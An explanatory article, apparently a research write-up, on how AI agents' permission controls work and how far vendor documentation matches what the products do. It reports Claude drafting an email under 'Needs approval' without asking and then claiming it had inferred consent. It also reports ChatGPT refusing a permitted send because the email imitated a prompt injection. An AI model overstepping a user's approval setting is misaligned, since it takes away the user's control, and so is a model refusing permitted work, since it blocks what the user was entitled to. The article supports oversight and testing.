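# AI Agent Permissions: What Vendors Write and What Their Products Do

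## How agent permissions work and what counts as a gap

An AI agent is a product in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An agent with access to email or files can send a message to the wrong person or delete the wrong file, so vendors build in permissions. These are settings and checks that determine which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may not take at all. Vendors also publish descriptions of these permissions, and people rely on them when they connect an agent to their inbox or their company's code, because few of them can inspect the software.

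Sometimes a product does something other than what the vendor's documentation led users to expect. Establishing that this has happened is harder than it sounds. A user who complains that an agent "didn't ask" may have found a broken control or may have misread an accurate help page. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what happens between the model's request and the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a good example because Anthropic publishes its rules in great detail.

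### One tool call, from request to execution

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code whether yesterday's change broke anything, and the model chooses to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*. The model instead produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, receives the request and determines how to handle it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* identifies Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model. Course slides from UT Austin split the same step into three layers: the model chooses the next step, the harness checks policy and routes the call to a tool, and the operating system sits underneath.

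Inside the harness the call passes a series of checks. Anthropic documents six of them, in this order, for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code's software kit:

1. Hooks, which are small programs that the user or the organisation has written. A hook can refuse the call outright. If it approves, the deny and ask rules below still apply.
2. Deny rules. A match ends the matter, and nobody sees a prompt.
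3. Ask rules. A match sends the call to a person, even in the mode that skips most prompts.
4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session. One mode approves file edits inside the working folder; another, `bypassPermissions`, approves nearly everything that has got this far.
5. Allow rules. A match lets the call run. Some calls need no rule to run here, such as reading a file in the working folder.
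6. A person, or an application standing in for one, decides whatever is left.

The rules and the mode are permission settings, which are choices that a user or administrator made earlier and the harness stored. If no rule covers `npm test` and the session is in the mode that Anthropic calls Manual, the call reaches the last step and the programmer sees an approval prompt. The example that Anthropic reproduces shows the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and up to four answers, one of which is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". That answer creates a standing permission. Claude Code writes an allow rule into a settings file, and from then on the same call stops at step five in every later session in that repository. The asterisk extends the approval to the same command with anything after it. A standing permission for file edits, by contrast, lapses when the session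 ends.

An automated reviewer is a model that judges an agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges most of the calls that the rules leave open. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar option for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Approval requests go to the user by default, but one setting sends eligible requests to a reviewer model instead. The reviewer receives only actions that already needed approval, so anything Codex is allowed to do inside its sandbox runs without review. If the review breaks down or times out, the action does not run.

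The last control is the sandbox, a boundary that the operating system puts around a running command. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the harness decides whether to allow a command before it runs, based on the command's text, while the operating system limits the process as it runs. The sandbox's limit therefore holds even if the command does more than its name suggests. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines as "test", but the harness checks only the text `npm test`.

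What a sandbox covers varies by product. In Claude Code, it is off by default and applies only to shell commands. Anthropic notes that Claude's tools for reading and editing files run outside it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Codex starts local sessions with a sandbox and no network access. OpenAI separates the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval rules, which determine when it must ask. The distinction is useful because requiring approval does not limit what a command can reach once it runs.

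### Deny, then ask, then allow

An allow rule lets Claude Code use a tool without approval, an ask rule makes it prompt the user first, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Anthropic says Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, regardless of how specific the rules are. If an administrator denies every command that begins with `aws`, the program for managing Amazon's cloud services, but allows the single command that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing. An ask rule likewise overrides a narrower allow rule. An allow rule in another settings file cannot override a deny rule either.

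A deny rule can block a whole tool or only the calls to it that match a pattern. If it blocks the whole tool, Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context, so the model never requests it. With a pattern rule, the tool stays available and Claude Code blocks only the matching calls. A tester who wants to see Claude Code refuse a call therefore needs a pattern rule.

Anthropic explicitly states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. What the user types into the conversation or keeps in `CLAUDE.md` (a file of standing instructions for the model) affects what the model attempts, but not what the harness allows. A rule in ordinary code gives the same answer to the same tool call every time, whereas a model's behaviour varies from run to run. An automated reviewer combines the two, because it is a model whose verdict the harness enforces. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How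 Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, class such checks as nondeterministic because they rely on a model.

### Where vendors describe permissions, and why the descriptions disagree

A vendor's written description of permissions is spread across setting labels, approval prompts, warnings, help pages, developer documentation, launch posts and system cards. A system card is a developer's published report on the testing and safeguards of a model or product. It may include results on how a model behaved in tests, which is different from what a particular button does in the app.

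Much of the disagreement arises because short descriptions leave out exceptions. A label has room for two or three words, while Claude Code's permissions page has thousands, a large share of them about exceptions. Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that by default "every file write and bash command asks for approval". But the permissions page lists more than a dozen shell commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, that normally run without a prompt. Few users would mind, because these commands only read. Still, the launch post's sentence is wrong as written, and a security officer who took it literally would expect a prompt before the agent printed a file's contents.

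Two passages on the same page can also conflict. Anthropic defines ask rules as prompting "whenever Claude Code tries to use the specified tool", but gives an exception much further down the page. When the sandbox is on with its default options, an ask rule for all shell commands produces no prompt for commands that run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's reason is that the sandbox boundary takes the place of the prompt. The later passage corrects the definition for readers who reach it.

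Documentation can also go out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still listed auto mode as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later announced it as the standard choice on four subscription plans, and by November it was the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. The mode that asks about most actions is called Manual on the screen and `default` in the configuration files, even though terminal sessions no longer start in it. When an action needs approval, this mode prompts the user in a terminal but refuses the action in an automated run with nobody to answer.

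Some promises depend on a third party. A connector gives an agent access to an outside account or service. OpenAI writes that Codex always requires approval for destructive connector calls when the tool is labeled as destructive. Whether the user sees a prompt therefore depends partly on how another company labeled its own tool.

### Comparing two tables

A gap is a difference between a product's written description and what the product does. A tester can find gaps by recording the documented outcome for each combination of permission setting and action, then trying the combination and comparing the result. The possible outcomes are that the action runs, the agent asks first, or the product refuses. Combinations with no documented outcome don't count as gaps. Michael and Roesner report a related distinction, from Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, between the "interaction-level" authorization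 that users select and the "system-level" authorization that takes effect.

A hypothetical email assistant has three settings and this help text: "Allow: the assistant uses your mailbox without asking. Ask: the assistant asks before it changes your mailbox or sends anything. Block: the assistant cannot use your mailbox." A tester tells it to read a message, create a draft and send a message under each setting.

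| Promised | Read a message | Create a draft | Send a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | run | run | run |
| Ask | not stated | ask | ask |
| Block | refuse | refuse | refuse |

| Observed | Read a message | Create a draft | Send a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | run | run | ask |
| Ask | run | run | ask |
| Block | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The help text matches the assistant's behavior in six of the nine cells. A seventh can't be compared because the help text does not cover reading under Ask. The other two cells are gaps. Under Ask, the assistant creates drafts without asking first, and under Allow, it stops for approval before sending, although the help text says it won't.

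The vendor might object to the finding about drafts, arguing that a draft reaches nobody and so perhaps does not "change your mailbox". The literal reading favours the tester, because a draft adds an item to the drafts folder. But this is a disagreement about what belongs in the promised table, so further testing cannot settle it. A tester does better to record the exact sentence behind each promised cell before starting, along with the product version and the date. Withdrawn access needs its own row, because a product can enforce Block when it is set from the start but fail to enforce it after an earlier Allow.

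In the observed table, an approval prompt counts only if it comes from the harness. A question the model writes in the chat, such as "Shall I send this?", doesn't count, because the harness might well have sent the message without it. If the model never attempts the action, the cell stays empty rather than being marked "refuse". One draft created without a prompt is enough to contradict "asks before it changes your mailbox", but ten prompts in a row don't prove that claim. An assistant that randomly skipped the prompt a quarter of the time would still prompt every time in about one of every eighteen runs of ten (0.75 to the tenth power is roughly 0.056).

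### Five cases

Michael and Roesner cite a *Guardian* report that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission. "Without permission" can describe five different situations, and not all of them make the vendor's text false.

The control may fail to do what the text says. The unprompted drafts in the email example are one such failure. In another, Michael and Roesner saw Anthropic's Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". Vendors sometimes document control failures after fixing them. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file-edit prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

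The text may also leave the case out, as the invented help page does for reading under Ask. OpenAI's sentence about destructive connector calls covers tools that are declared destructive but leaves open what happens when a tool has no such declaration. Vague wording has much the same effect. Anthropic writes that in Manual mode Claude Code asks before "most actions that edit files, run shell commands, or reach the network". Because of the word "most", no single unprompted action can contradict the sentence, and a user cannot use it to fill in any cell of the table.

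Accurate documentation can still mislead users. The University of Vermont's help-desk guide, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, lists the most common mistake as assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Anthropic's documentation states plainly that the sandbox covers only shell commands. The university gives no count, so the ranking is probably the impression of its help-desk staff, but the confusion is easy to believe.

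File paths can mislead users in a similar way. In Claude Code's sandbox settings, a leading slash means the root of the disk, but in a permission rule it means a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. A deny rule for `/secrets` in a user's personal settings therefore protects a folder inside Claude's own configuration directory and not the project's `secrets` folder. Anthropic documents this exact example, and Claude Code behaves as documented.

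In other cases the vendor documents the control's limits. Anthropic warns that deny rules for reading and editing files do not apply to a script that opens files itself, and that a rule about a shell command matches the command's text and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends using the sandbox when the restriction has to hold. Whether such a warning removes the gap depends on which text goes into the promised table. The product behaves as the full page describes, but it does not match the one-line definition near the top, which says that deny rules prevent Claude Code from using the specified tool. A finding should name the text it uses, because a vendor will point to the full page and an aggrieved user to the short definition, and each can be right.

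Finally, the user may have given the model an instruction that no control enforced. Telling the model "Don't push this until I've looked at it" doesn't by itself create a rule in the harness. Auto mode helps somewhat, because its automated reviewer treats a stated boundary as a reason to block. But the reviewer finds the boundary by rereading the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that the boundary can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message. "For a hard guarantee", the company advises a deny rule. If the agent pushes despite the user's instruction, the model has disobeyed, perhaps with serious results, but the description of the permission settings is still true. A different claim may be false, such as one in a system card about how reliably the model follows instructions.

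### More freedom than promised, or less

Of the three outcomes, refusing leaves the agent the least freedom, asking leaves it more, and running leaves it the most. A gap can mean the agent has more freedom than documented or less. The email assistant, for example, creates drafts more freely than the help text describes but sends messages less freely.

When an agent has more freedom than its vendor describes, users lose the chance to stop some actions, which matters most when those actions can't be undone. When an agent asks for permission more often than its vendor describes, it can also do harm indirectly, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Michael and Roesner, drawing on earlier research into permission systems, note that users overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much, and Anthropic acknowledges that some developers skip Claude Code's permission checks altogether.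 Extra prompts can lead users to grant standing permission or switch to a mode with no prompts at all.

An unexpected restriction is not a gap if the vendor's documentation describes it. For example, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all shell commands, when a session enters auto mode, and restores them when the session leaves that mode. A user who saved such a rule may be surprised when the automated reviewer blocks commands that used to run, but Anthropic documents the suspension.

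Users are also more likely to notice a gap that restricts an agent than one that gives it more freedom. An unwanted prompt interrupts the user and shows exactly which action triggered it. When an agent acts without a promised prompt, nothing on the screen alerts the user, who finds out by checking the drafts folder, reading a log or hearing from the recipient. Complaints from ordinary use will therefore tend to undercount the gaps that give agents more freedom, unless somebody checks each setting for them.

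## Hands-on tests of commercial agents

Michael and Roesner of the University of Washington ran such a check on five products in the second half of May and the first week of June 2026. Two were from Anthropic: the Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The other three were from OpenAI: Codex, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and its agent mode, which works in a remote web browser.

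### The walkthrough

The researchers adapted a method that Light, Burgess and Duguay published in 2018 for studying apps. In a walkthrough, a tester goes through a product as an ordinary user would, tries each setting and writes down the result. Michael and Roesner's version had six steps:

1. Set up the agent in a clean environment, such as a private browser window or an isolated virtual machine, with an account created for the study.
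2. Go through the menus and list the permission settings on offer.
3. Grant a small number of permissions. The chatbots got access to a Gmail account that existed only for the experiment, and the desktop agents got a local folder. Agent mode had no permissions to grant.
4. Ask for tasks that the agent should be able to do under the current settings, such as drafting and sending an email.
5. Repeat under every other available setting, in a new session each time.
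6. Withdraw the permission, ask for the same tasks again, and look at whether the menus show the withdrawal.

Testers need a clean account because a forgotten "always allow" from months earlier could let an action run without a prompt, leading them to report a gap that isn't there. They need new sessions for the same reason, since some approvals last for one conversation. The last step has to check both the permissions menu and the agent's actual access, because the menu can omit a permission the agent still has or list one it has lost.

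Michael and Roesner kept notes, screenshots and videos throughout. When a result was significant or surprising, they repeated the process in a fresh session before relying on it.

### A draft under "Needs approval"

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each action in Gmail: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The researchers selected "Needs approval" for creating drafts and had Claude write an email. Claude created the draft without showing an approval prompt.

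This behaviour contradicts the label "Needs approval", whose meaning is clear without a help page. A user who wanted to see every draft first had already picked the strictest option short of a ban. Michael and Roesner point out that such a user could stop the behaviour only by giving up the tool.

Anthropic might answer that the user approved the draft by asking for it. Claude gave a similar explanation when the researchers questioned it, saying that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The argument has some merit, because a setting that treats a request as approval would still stop Claude from drafting emails that nobody had mentioned, so it would differ from "Always allow". But users can't learn this from the label, and such a setting doesn't help someone who wants to check the recipient and the wording before anything reaches the mailbox.

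The researchers saw a draft appear on screen without an approval prompt, but the product might have tried to show a prompt and failed. They could check this because Claude's web version happened to write its tool calls to the browser's console, a log that browsers provide for developers. There they found the request to create the draft, which used MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools). The request contained the entry `approvalRequired: false`, so the missing prompt was not a display fault. Some part of Anthropic's software had marked the request as not needing approval.

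The entry doesn't identify which component wrote it, or on what grounds. Michael and Roesner interpret it to mean that an automated reviewer sometimes decides under "Needs approval" without notifying the user. That could well be right, but the log would look the same if a fixed rule exempted drafts, or if the user's choice never reached the code that builds the request. Claude's own explanation supports their interpretation, but a model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence about the software around it.

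A further test could help separate these possibilities. If a fixed rule exempts drafts, Claude will create them without a prompt however the tester words the request. If a model infers consent from the conversation, prompts should appear more often when Claude, rather than the user, suggested drafting the email. The label is wrong under all three explanations, so the finding doesn't depend on the result, but the extent of the problem does. A fixed exemption would affect only drafts, whereas a model that infers consent might also allow actions with larger consequences without a prompt.

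Michael and Roesner write that they "consistently reproduced" the behaviour on at least three occasions across June and July, and they reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The repeats make a one-off glitch unlikely, but the paper doesn't give the total number of attempts, so the rate can't be calculated.

### Folder permissions that outlast the task

Claude Cowork asks before it deletes files in a folder the user has connected. According to Michael and Roesner, Anthropic worded the approval prompt in a way that suggests starting a new task ends the permission. They found that a new task starts without the permission, but the old task keeps it. Old tasks stay in the app's history, and if someone reopens one, the agent can still delete files in that folder.

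Anthropic could defend the wording, since the new task does have to ask again. But a user who approves deletions to tidy up one afternoon would probably take the prompt to mean that the approval ends when they move on. Permission to read a folder persisted in the same way. The researchers found no way for a user to permanently withdraw either permission except through the operating system, if it has such a feature, or by uninstalling Cowork.

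Step six is designed to catch results like this. A tester who tried only new tasks would have recorded that the permission had lapsed.

Anthropic has since changed how Cowork runs tasks. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans now run on its servers and reach the user's computer through the desktop app, while tasks started on a user's computer before 6 October keep running there. Michael and Roesner therefore tested an arrangement that Anthropic is phasing out on those plans. Anthropic writes that, under the new arrangement, Cowork checks each local file or tool against the user's existing permissions before using it. If those permissions are kept in one central list, disconnecting a folder might cut off old sessions too. A tester could check this by disconnecting a folder and then reopening a task that used it.

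The current help text doesn't specify how long an approval lasts. Anthropic promises that Cowork "requires your explicit permission before permanently deleting any files", which could mean one prompt per deletion, per folder or per task. Further down the page, Anthropic makes an exception for computer use, in which Claude clicks and types in the user's own apps. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that users can delete a task at any time. Deleting the task would presumably end the permission attached to it, but that passage doesn't mention permissions.

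### OpenAI's three products

Codex, like Claude, has an automated reviewer, but OpenAI gives the reviewer its own setting. Michael and Roesner found that the reviewer was off by default and that users could turn it off again at any time, which agrees with OpenAI's documentation. Users who read the setting know who is deciding, but the researchers criticize the control's design as too coarse. Once on, the reviewer covers every tool in the session, so a user can't leave routine file edits to it and still decide personally on, for example, network access.

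ChatGPT's chat mode erred towards caution. The researchers asked it to send an email whose text imitated a prompt injection, an instruction planted in content to hijack the agent that reads it. ChatGPT declined, citing "OpenAI's safety checks", even though the user had written the email and allowed the action in the permission settings. Michael and Roesner consider this less risky than Claude's unprompted draft, which seems right, but they count both as cases where users have less control than the interface suggests.

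ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings. Users could not approve or deny its actions in the remote browser, and it opened Gmail and did other things there without the permission it needed in ordinary chat. Gmail permissions that a user had set in chat might therefore have no effect after they switched to agent mode.

If OpenAI described the Gmail permission as applying to all of ChatGPT, this would be a gap between what the company writes and what its product does. Without such a description, the finding is that a control is missing.

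### What the researchers could not see

Michael and Roesner could see only what the agents displayed and did, plus Claude's console log. Their classification of permission systems includes a category for how a system stores a user's policy internally, which they fill in for the research prototypes but leave blank for all five commercial agents. They also note that the products change quickly.

This particularly affects the Cowork result. The researchers observed that an old task could still use its folder, but they did not observe where Cowork stores the permission or which component checks it. They classify Cowork's enforcement as partly user approval and partly best-effort compliance by the agent. Best-effort compliance means that nothing outside the model enforces the policy. This is a serious criticism, but outside observation supports it only weakly, because a harness that stored permissions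 separately for each task and never deleted them would produce the same result on screen.

### Anthropic's wording since the tests

Michael and Roesner report no reply from Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't mention the finding in its help pages, but it has rewritten the related passages without giving a reason.

In August 2026, Claude gained the ability to send Gmail messages as well as draft them. "You control when it needs your approval," Anthropic wrote on X, according to TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* said that, by default, "each action Claude takes on your behalf requires your explicit approval". Anthropic later added "outside Auto mode" to that sentence. According to the later version, Claude can take these actions in Auto mode without asking unless an automated check flags them as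 risky or the user's organisation requires approval, and the check "can miss risky actions".

The exception is a large one, because Auto is becoming the default. Anthropic is rolling it out as the standard choice on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, with Manual remaining the default on most Enterprise accounts. Anthropic also now sets out what each permission does in each mode. Rearranged slightly, its table reads:

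| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | runs | runs without the automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | runs |
| Needs approval | asks | runs, unless the automated check flags the action | runs |
| Always ask | asks | asks | asks |
| Blocked | refuses | refuses | refuses |

This is close to ideal for a tester, since the vendor has filled in the promised table. The table also shows that "Needs approval" reliably produces a prompt only in Manual mode, so the label misleads anyone who reads nothing else. Michael and Roesner recorded a draft being created without asking, which would match Anthropic's current documentation if the user were in Auto mode. The researchers may have come across an early form of that mode, but Anthropic's pages don't connect the two.

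"Always ask" is new, and it addresses the researchers' objection that users couldn't insist on a prompt. The earlier version of Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* listed only the three older settings. Anthropic now directs readers of that page to the new one, but still lists only the original three choices for administrators. "Always ask" is reaching accounts gradually and doesn't fully work yet in Dispatch and research. It covers only the tool the user picked, and Claude may get the same information through another tool without asking. Later choosing "Always allow" for the tool or its group, even on a phone in the middle of a chat, overrides "Always ask".

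Anthropic's new promise is that Claude "is built to ask before each use of that tool". This describes how Anthropic built the product, so a single use without asking would not strictly contradict it, though it would contradict "asks before each use". A tester would do better to quote the plainer wording in the table on the same page, "Asks for permission".

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers the browser extension, contradicts itself on whether Claude asks for permission in "Skip all approvals" mode (formerly "Act without asking"). Anthropic writes that Claude "doesn't pause to ask" in this mode, but further down it lists actions that need the user's explicit permission regardless of mode, including granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into websites. If Claude reaches a password field in this mode, its behaviour will contradict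 one of the two passages whether or not it asks first.

Anthropic's pages differ even on whether Claude can write an email. In *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, a help page from the feature's beta period, Anthropic stated that the integration could not create or modify emails, which was presumably true then. But on a documentation page that lists the newer Ultra plan, the company still writes that Claude "can't create, send, or modify messages". A user who trusted that page would see no reason to look for an approval setting.

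### Eighteen web agents

Michael and Roesner's results cover five agents from two companies, a small sample of a large market, so they can't establish how common gaps are across the industry. For comparison, Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found run-time approval, the mechanism behind approval prompts, in 15 of them.

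*Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (Zhang and Wang, April 2026) surveys how 18 commercial web agents handle authorisation. Michael and Roesner summarise three of its findings. Permission schemes were often too coarse for users to grant one permission without granting others. Options for withdrawing access were missing or deceptive. The systems applied broader authorisation than users had selected on screen.

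When a user connects Gmail to Claude, Google shows a consent screen that includes permission to send email. Claude's own settings then narrow what Claude will do with that access. Anthropic explains this on its help page for users who are surprised to see sending on Google's screen. If a user sets sending to "Blocked" in Claude, the permission on record with Google still covers sending. The block works as long as Claude's software honours it, but if that software fails, nothing on Google's side will stop the message.

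The same arrangement complicates withdrawing access, because users can either disconnect the Google account inside Claude or delete Claude's connections in their Google account settings. Anthropic mentions the second method only as a fix for connection problems. A thorough tester would try each method separately and record what Claude can still access.

An agent with no button for withdrawing access is missing a control. If it has a "Disconnect" button but access continues after the user clicks it, the control is deceptive. This is more serious because the vendor has described the product wrongly, and the user stops worrying about access that still exists. Michael and Roesner do not say how many of the 18 agents had either problem, but they report that their own tests echoed several of Zhang and Wang's findings.

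### How many runs a test needs

One run per setting isn't enough, because some permission checks rely on a model and their results can vary between runs. A tester often can't tell from outside whether a check uses a model or a fixed rule in ordinary code.

Suppose a gap occurs in a share p of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that it occurs in none of n runs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, ten runs give about a 40% chance of seeing the gap, and reaching 95% takes 59 runs.

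| Gap occurs on | Seen within 3 runs | Seen within 10 runs | Seen within 59 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 88% | 99.9% | almost certain | 5 |
| 20% of runs | 49% | 89% | almost certain | 14 |
| 5% of runs | 14% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% of runs | 3% | 10% | 45% | 299 |

A handful of runs is usually enough to catch a control that fails half the time, but will rarely catch one that fails once in a hundred. Rare failures can still matter a good deal. An agent that sends 200 emails a month and fails to ask for approval on 1% of them sends about two unapproved emails a month.

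The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how often Claude wrote drafts unprompted. If Michael and Roesner made exactly three repeat attempts and saw the behaviour in all three, a low rate is unlikely, because a behaviour that occurs on 37% of runs would appear in all three only about 5% of the time. If they needed a dozen attempts to see it three times, the rate could be much lower. Their word "consistently" suggests that the first case is closer, but elsewhere in the paper they write that Claude "sometimes" behaves this way.

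The formula assumes independent runs, but runs that repeat one request on one account may not be independent. Companies often release a change to some accounts before others, as Anthropic is doing with "Always ask". If a faulty version has reached 5% of accounts and fails every time there, 59 runs on one account have a 5% chance of finding it, the same as a single run. Wording can have the same effect, since a reviewer model that treats one phrasing as consent may do so every time. Spreading the runs over several accounts, phrasings and days finds such faults far more often than repeating one request.

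When no run shows a gap, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on how often one occurs. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and 59 clean runs with a rate as high as about 5%. The limit never reaches zero, so no number of runs can confirm a promise that an agent will "always" ask. It also applies only to the product version, accounts and kinds of request tested.

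Only runs in which the agent attempted the action count towards n. For example, a tester might ask an agent to send an email 59 times, but the agent tries to send it in only 20 runs and stops in the others to ask who the recipient is. If those 20 attempts pass without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

All this makes complete testing slow. Anthropic's current table has twelve combinations of mode and setting. Trying each of three actions 59 times in every combination takes 2,124 runs, or about 70 hours at two minutes a run. A tester with less time could focus on the seven combinations where Anthropic promises a prompt or a refusal, since a failure there would give the agent more freedom than its user chose. Testing only whether the agent sends email in those seven would take 413 runs, or about 14 hours.

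## Comparing descriptions with program code

Testing an agent by hand can take hundreds of runs, and the tester may still not know which component made a decision. Researchers who can obtain a program's code can instead compare the capabilities its author describes with those the code contains. Software does most of this work, so a single team can check tens of thousands of programs.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, illustrate the idea with a weather tool. The developer describes it as a way to look up the weather, but its code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The description mentions none of these three actions, though the developer may have good reasons for them, such as making recommendations later.

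### What Google's documentation left out

Researchers compared Android apps in this way long before there were agents. In 2011, Android developers had to list the permissions their apps needed, and Android showed users the list at installation. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) examined whether developers asked for more permissions than their apps used.

To find out, they needed to know which Android functions required which permissions, but Google's documentation gave this for only 78 functions. So they altered a copy of Android 2.2 to log every permission check, used software to call as many functions as possible, and confirmed the results by running tests with and without each permission. They ran 85% of the functions and found permission checks on 1,259.

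Comparing 78 with 1,259 is a little unfair to Google, because 428 of those functions were internal interfaces that Google advised developers not to use. The documentation covered about one in ten of the 816 ordinary functions with permission checks.

Six of the 78 documented requirements didn't match Android's code. In one case Google named a permission that didn't exist, and five of the 900 apps in the main study requested it. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had made its mistakes in the documentation or in Android itself, so somebody still has to decide which is wrong. If the documentation was right, some of the six could be security flaws.

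After completing the permission map, the researchers built a tool called Stowaway, which finds the protected functions that a compiled app calls and works out which permissions they need. Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 apps (35.8%) for requesting permissions they didn't need. The researchers had already checked its warnings by hand on 40 other apps and found that 3 of the 42 were wrong.

More than half of the flagged apps requested just one permission they didn't need, which suggests that developers were confused more than greedy. For example, 81% of the apps that requested camera access unnecessarily were opening the phone's own camera app, which already had that access. Felt and colleagues attributed many of these errors to poor documentation. If they are right, gaps in Google's documentation led app developers to publish inaccurate permission lists.

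### Apps that differ from their neighbours

A permission list is fairly easy to compare with code because each permission corresponds to particular functions. A description in ordinary language is harder to compare because it has no fixed vocabulary. Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014), in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, avoided this problem by comparing apps with one another. They sorted 22,521 Android apps into 32 groups by the topics in their descriptions, such as navigation and travel. Within each group, they looked for apps that made unusual use of sensitive functions. They identified these functions with the permission map from Felt and colleagues.

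One outlier was a guide to London restaurants. Its code sent the user's phone number, device identifier and account details to an advertising service, and the developer hadn't mentioned this.

The researchers then inspected the five strangest apps in each group, 160 in all. They judged 26% malicious, 13% dubious and 61% benign. Some of the benign apps had been put in the wrong group.

This method's weakness is that it measures how unusual an app is, which is only loosely related to whether its description is accurate. Two poker games stood out because they didn't collect personal data, while many of the apps grouped with them did. If every weather app secretly copied its users' contacts, none would stand out for doing so.

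### One MCP server in three

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because they can read a description alongside the code and judge whether the two agree. Shi and colleagues used one to check MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. An agent's model chooses tools from their descriptions without seeing the code, and MCP doesn't verify that the descriptions are accurate.

Under their definition, a tool is inconsistent if its described function differs from the function in the code, or if running it has effects that the description doesn't disclose. The second condition works in one direction only. A developer who warns of an effect that never happens hasn't created an inconsistency. Shi and colleagues divide the failures into seven types and illustrate them with an imaginary file-search tool:

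| Type | Description | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | searches local files only |
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | also searches cloud storage |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | searches by name |
| Undisclosed resource use | "Search local files by name" | indexes the whole disk first |
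| Undisclosed change | "Search local files by name" | also changes a folder's permissions |
| Undisclosed data transfer | "Search local files by name" | also uploads the search term |

The detector, DCIChecker, works in two stages. It first extracts each tool's name, input format and description, then collects the code behind the tool by following function calls up to three levels deep. In the second stage, it prompts the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, once to judge whether the description and code are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt tells the model to weigh both explanations and decide.

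The first two questions ask the same thing, but their wording greatly affects the results. On 400 real, hand-labelled tools, the first question alone caught only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second caught all of them, but about one in five of its warnings was false. With the third prompt to settle disagreements, DCIChecker caught 97.46% of the inconsistencies, and 96.00% of its warnings were correct.

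That last figure is probably too high. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools in the sample, but only about 11% of the tools it examined in the full study. Of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample, five (2.5%) were inconsistent. If the same rate holds for the roughly 15,100 tools it did not flag in the full study, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and caught around 83% of the total. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five misses, but the published count of inconsistent tools is more likely to be too low than too high.

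In the full study, DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent and found at least one such tool in 775 of 2,214 servers (35%). The rate for servers is much higher partly because the average server has nearly nine tools. About 76 of the 1,907 warnings are probably false, but even if each were the only warning on its server, about 700 servers (32%) would still have a real inconsistency. About 8% of the servers account for 60% of the inconsistent tools. All the servers were written in Python, so the rates may not hold for other languages.

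Overclaiming was the most common type of mismatch, at 35% of cases, while undisclosed effects made up about a quarter. Many mismatches are harmless. For example, one developer described a tool as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates. An agent that chose it would only get a useless answer.

In another case, a developer wrote that a tool for submitting orders to an exchange shows a confirmation prompt and requires the user's explicit approval, but the code submits the order immediately. Shi and colleagues count this as a missing safeguard, and it may well be one. But approval prompts usually come from the agent's harness, and the developer might have been relying on that. Whether the description is true would then depend on which agent runs the tool and whether the user has chosen "always allow", so it can't be determined from the server's code alone.

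### Declared and actual capabilities in skills

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a particular job. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, turned the comparison into simple set arithmetic. They split each skill into its metadata (the description and any formal declarations), its code and its instructions. The metadata gives the declared set D, and the code and instructions give the actual set A. Both sets draw on the same list of 29 capabilities in seven categories:

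- **Network**, such as sending data to a website
- **Filesystem**, such as reading, writing or deleting files
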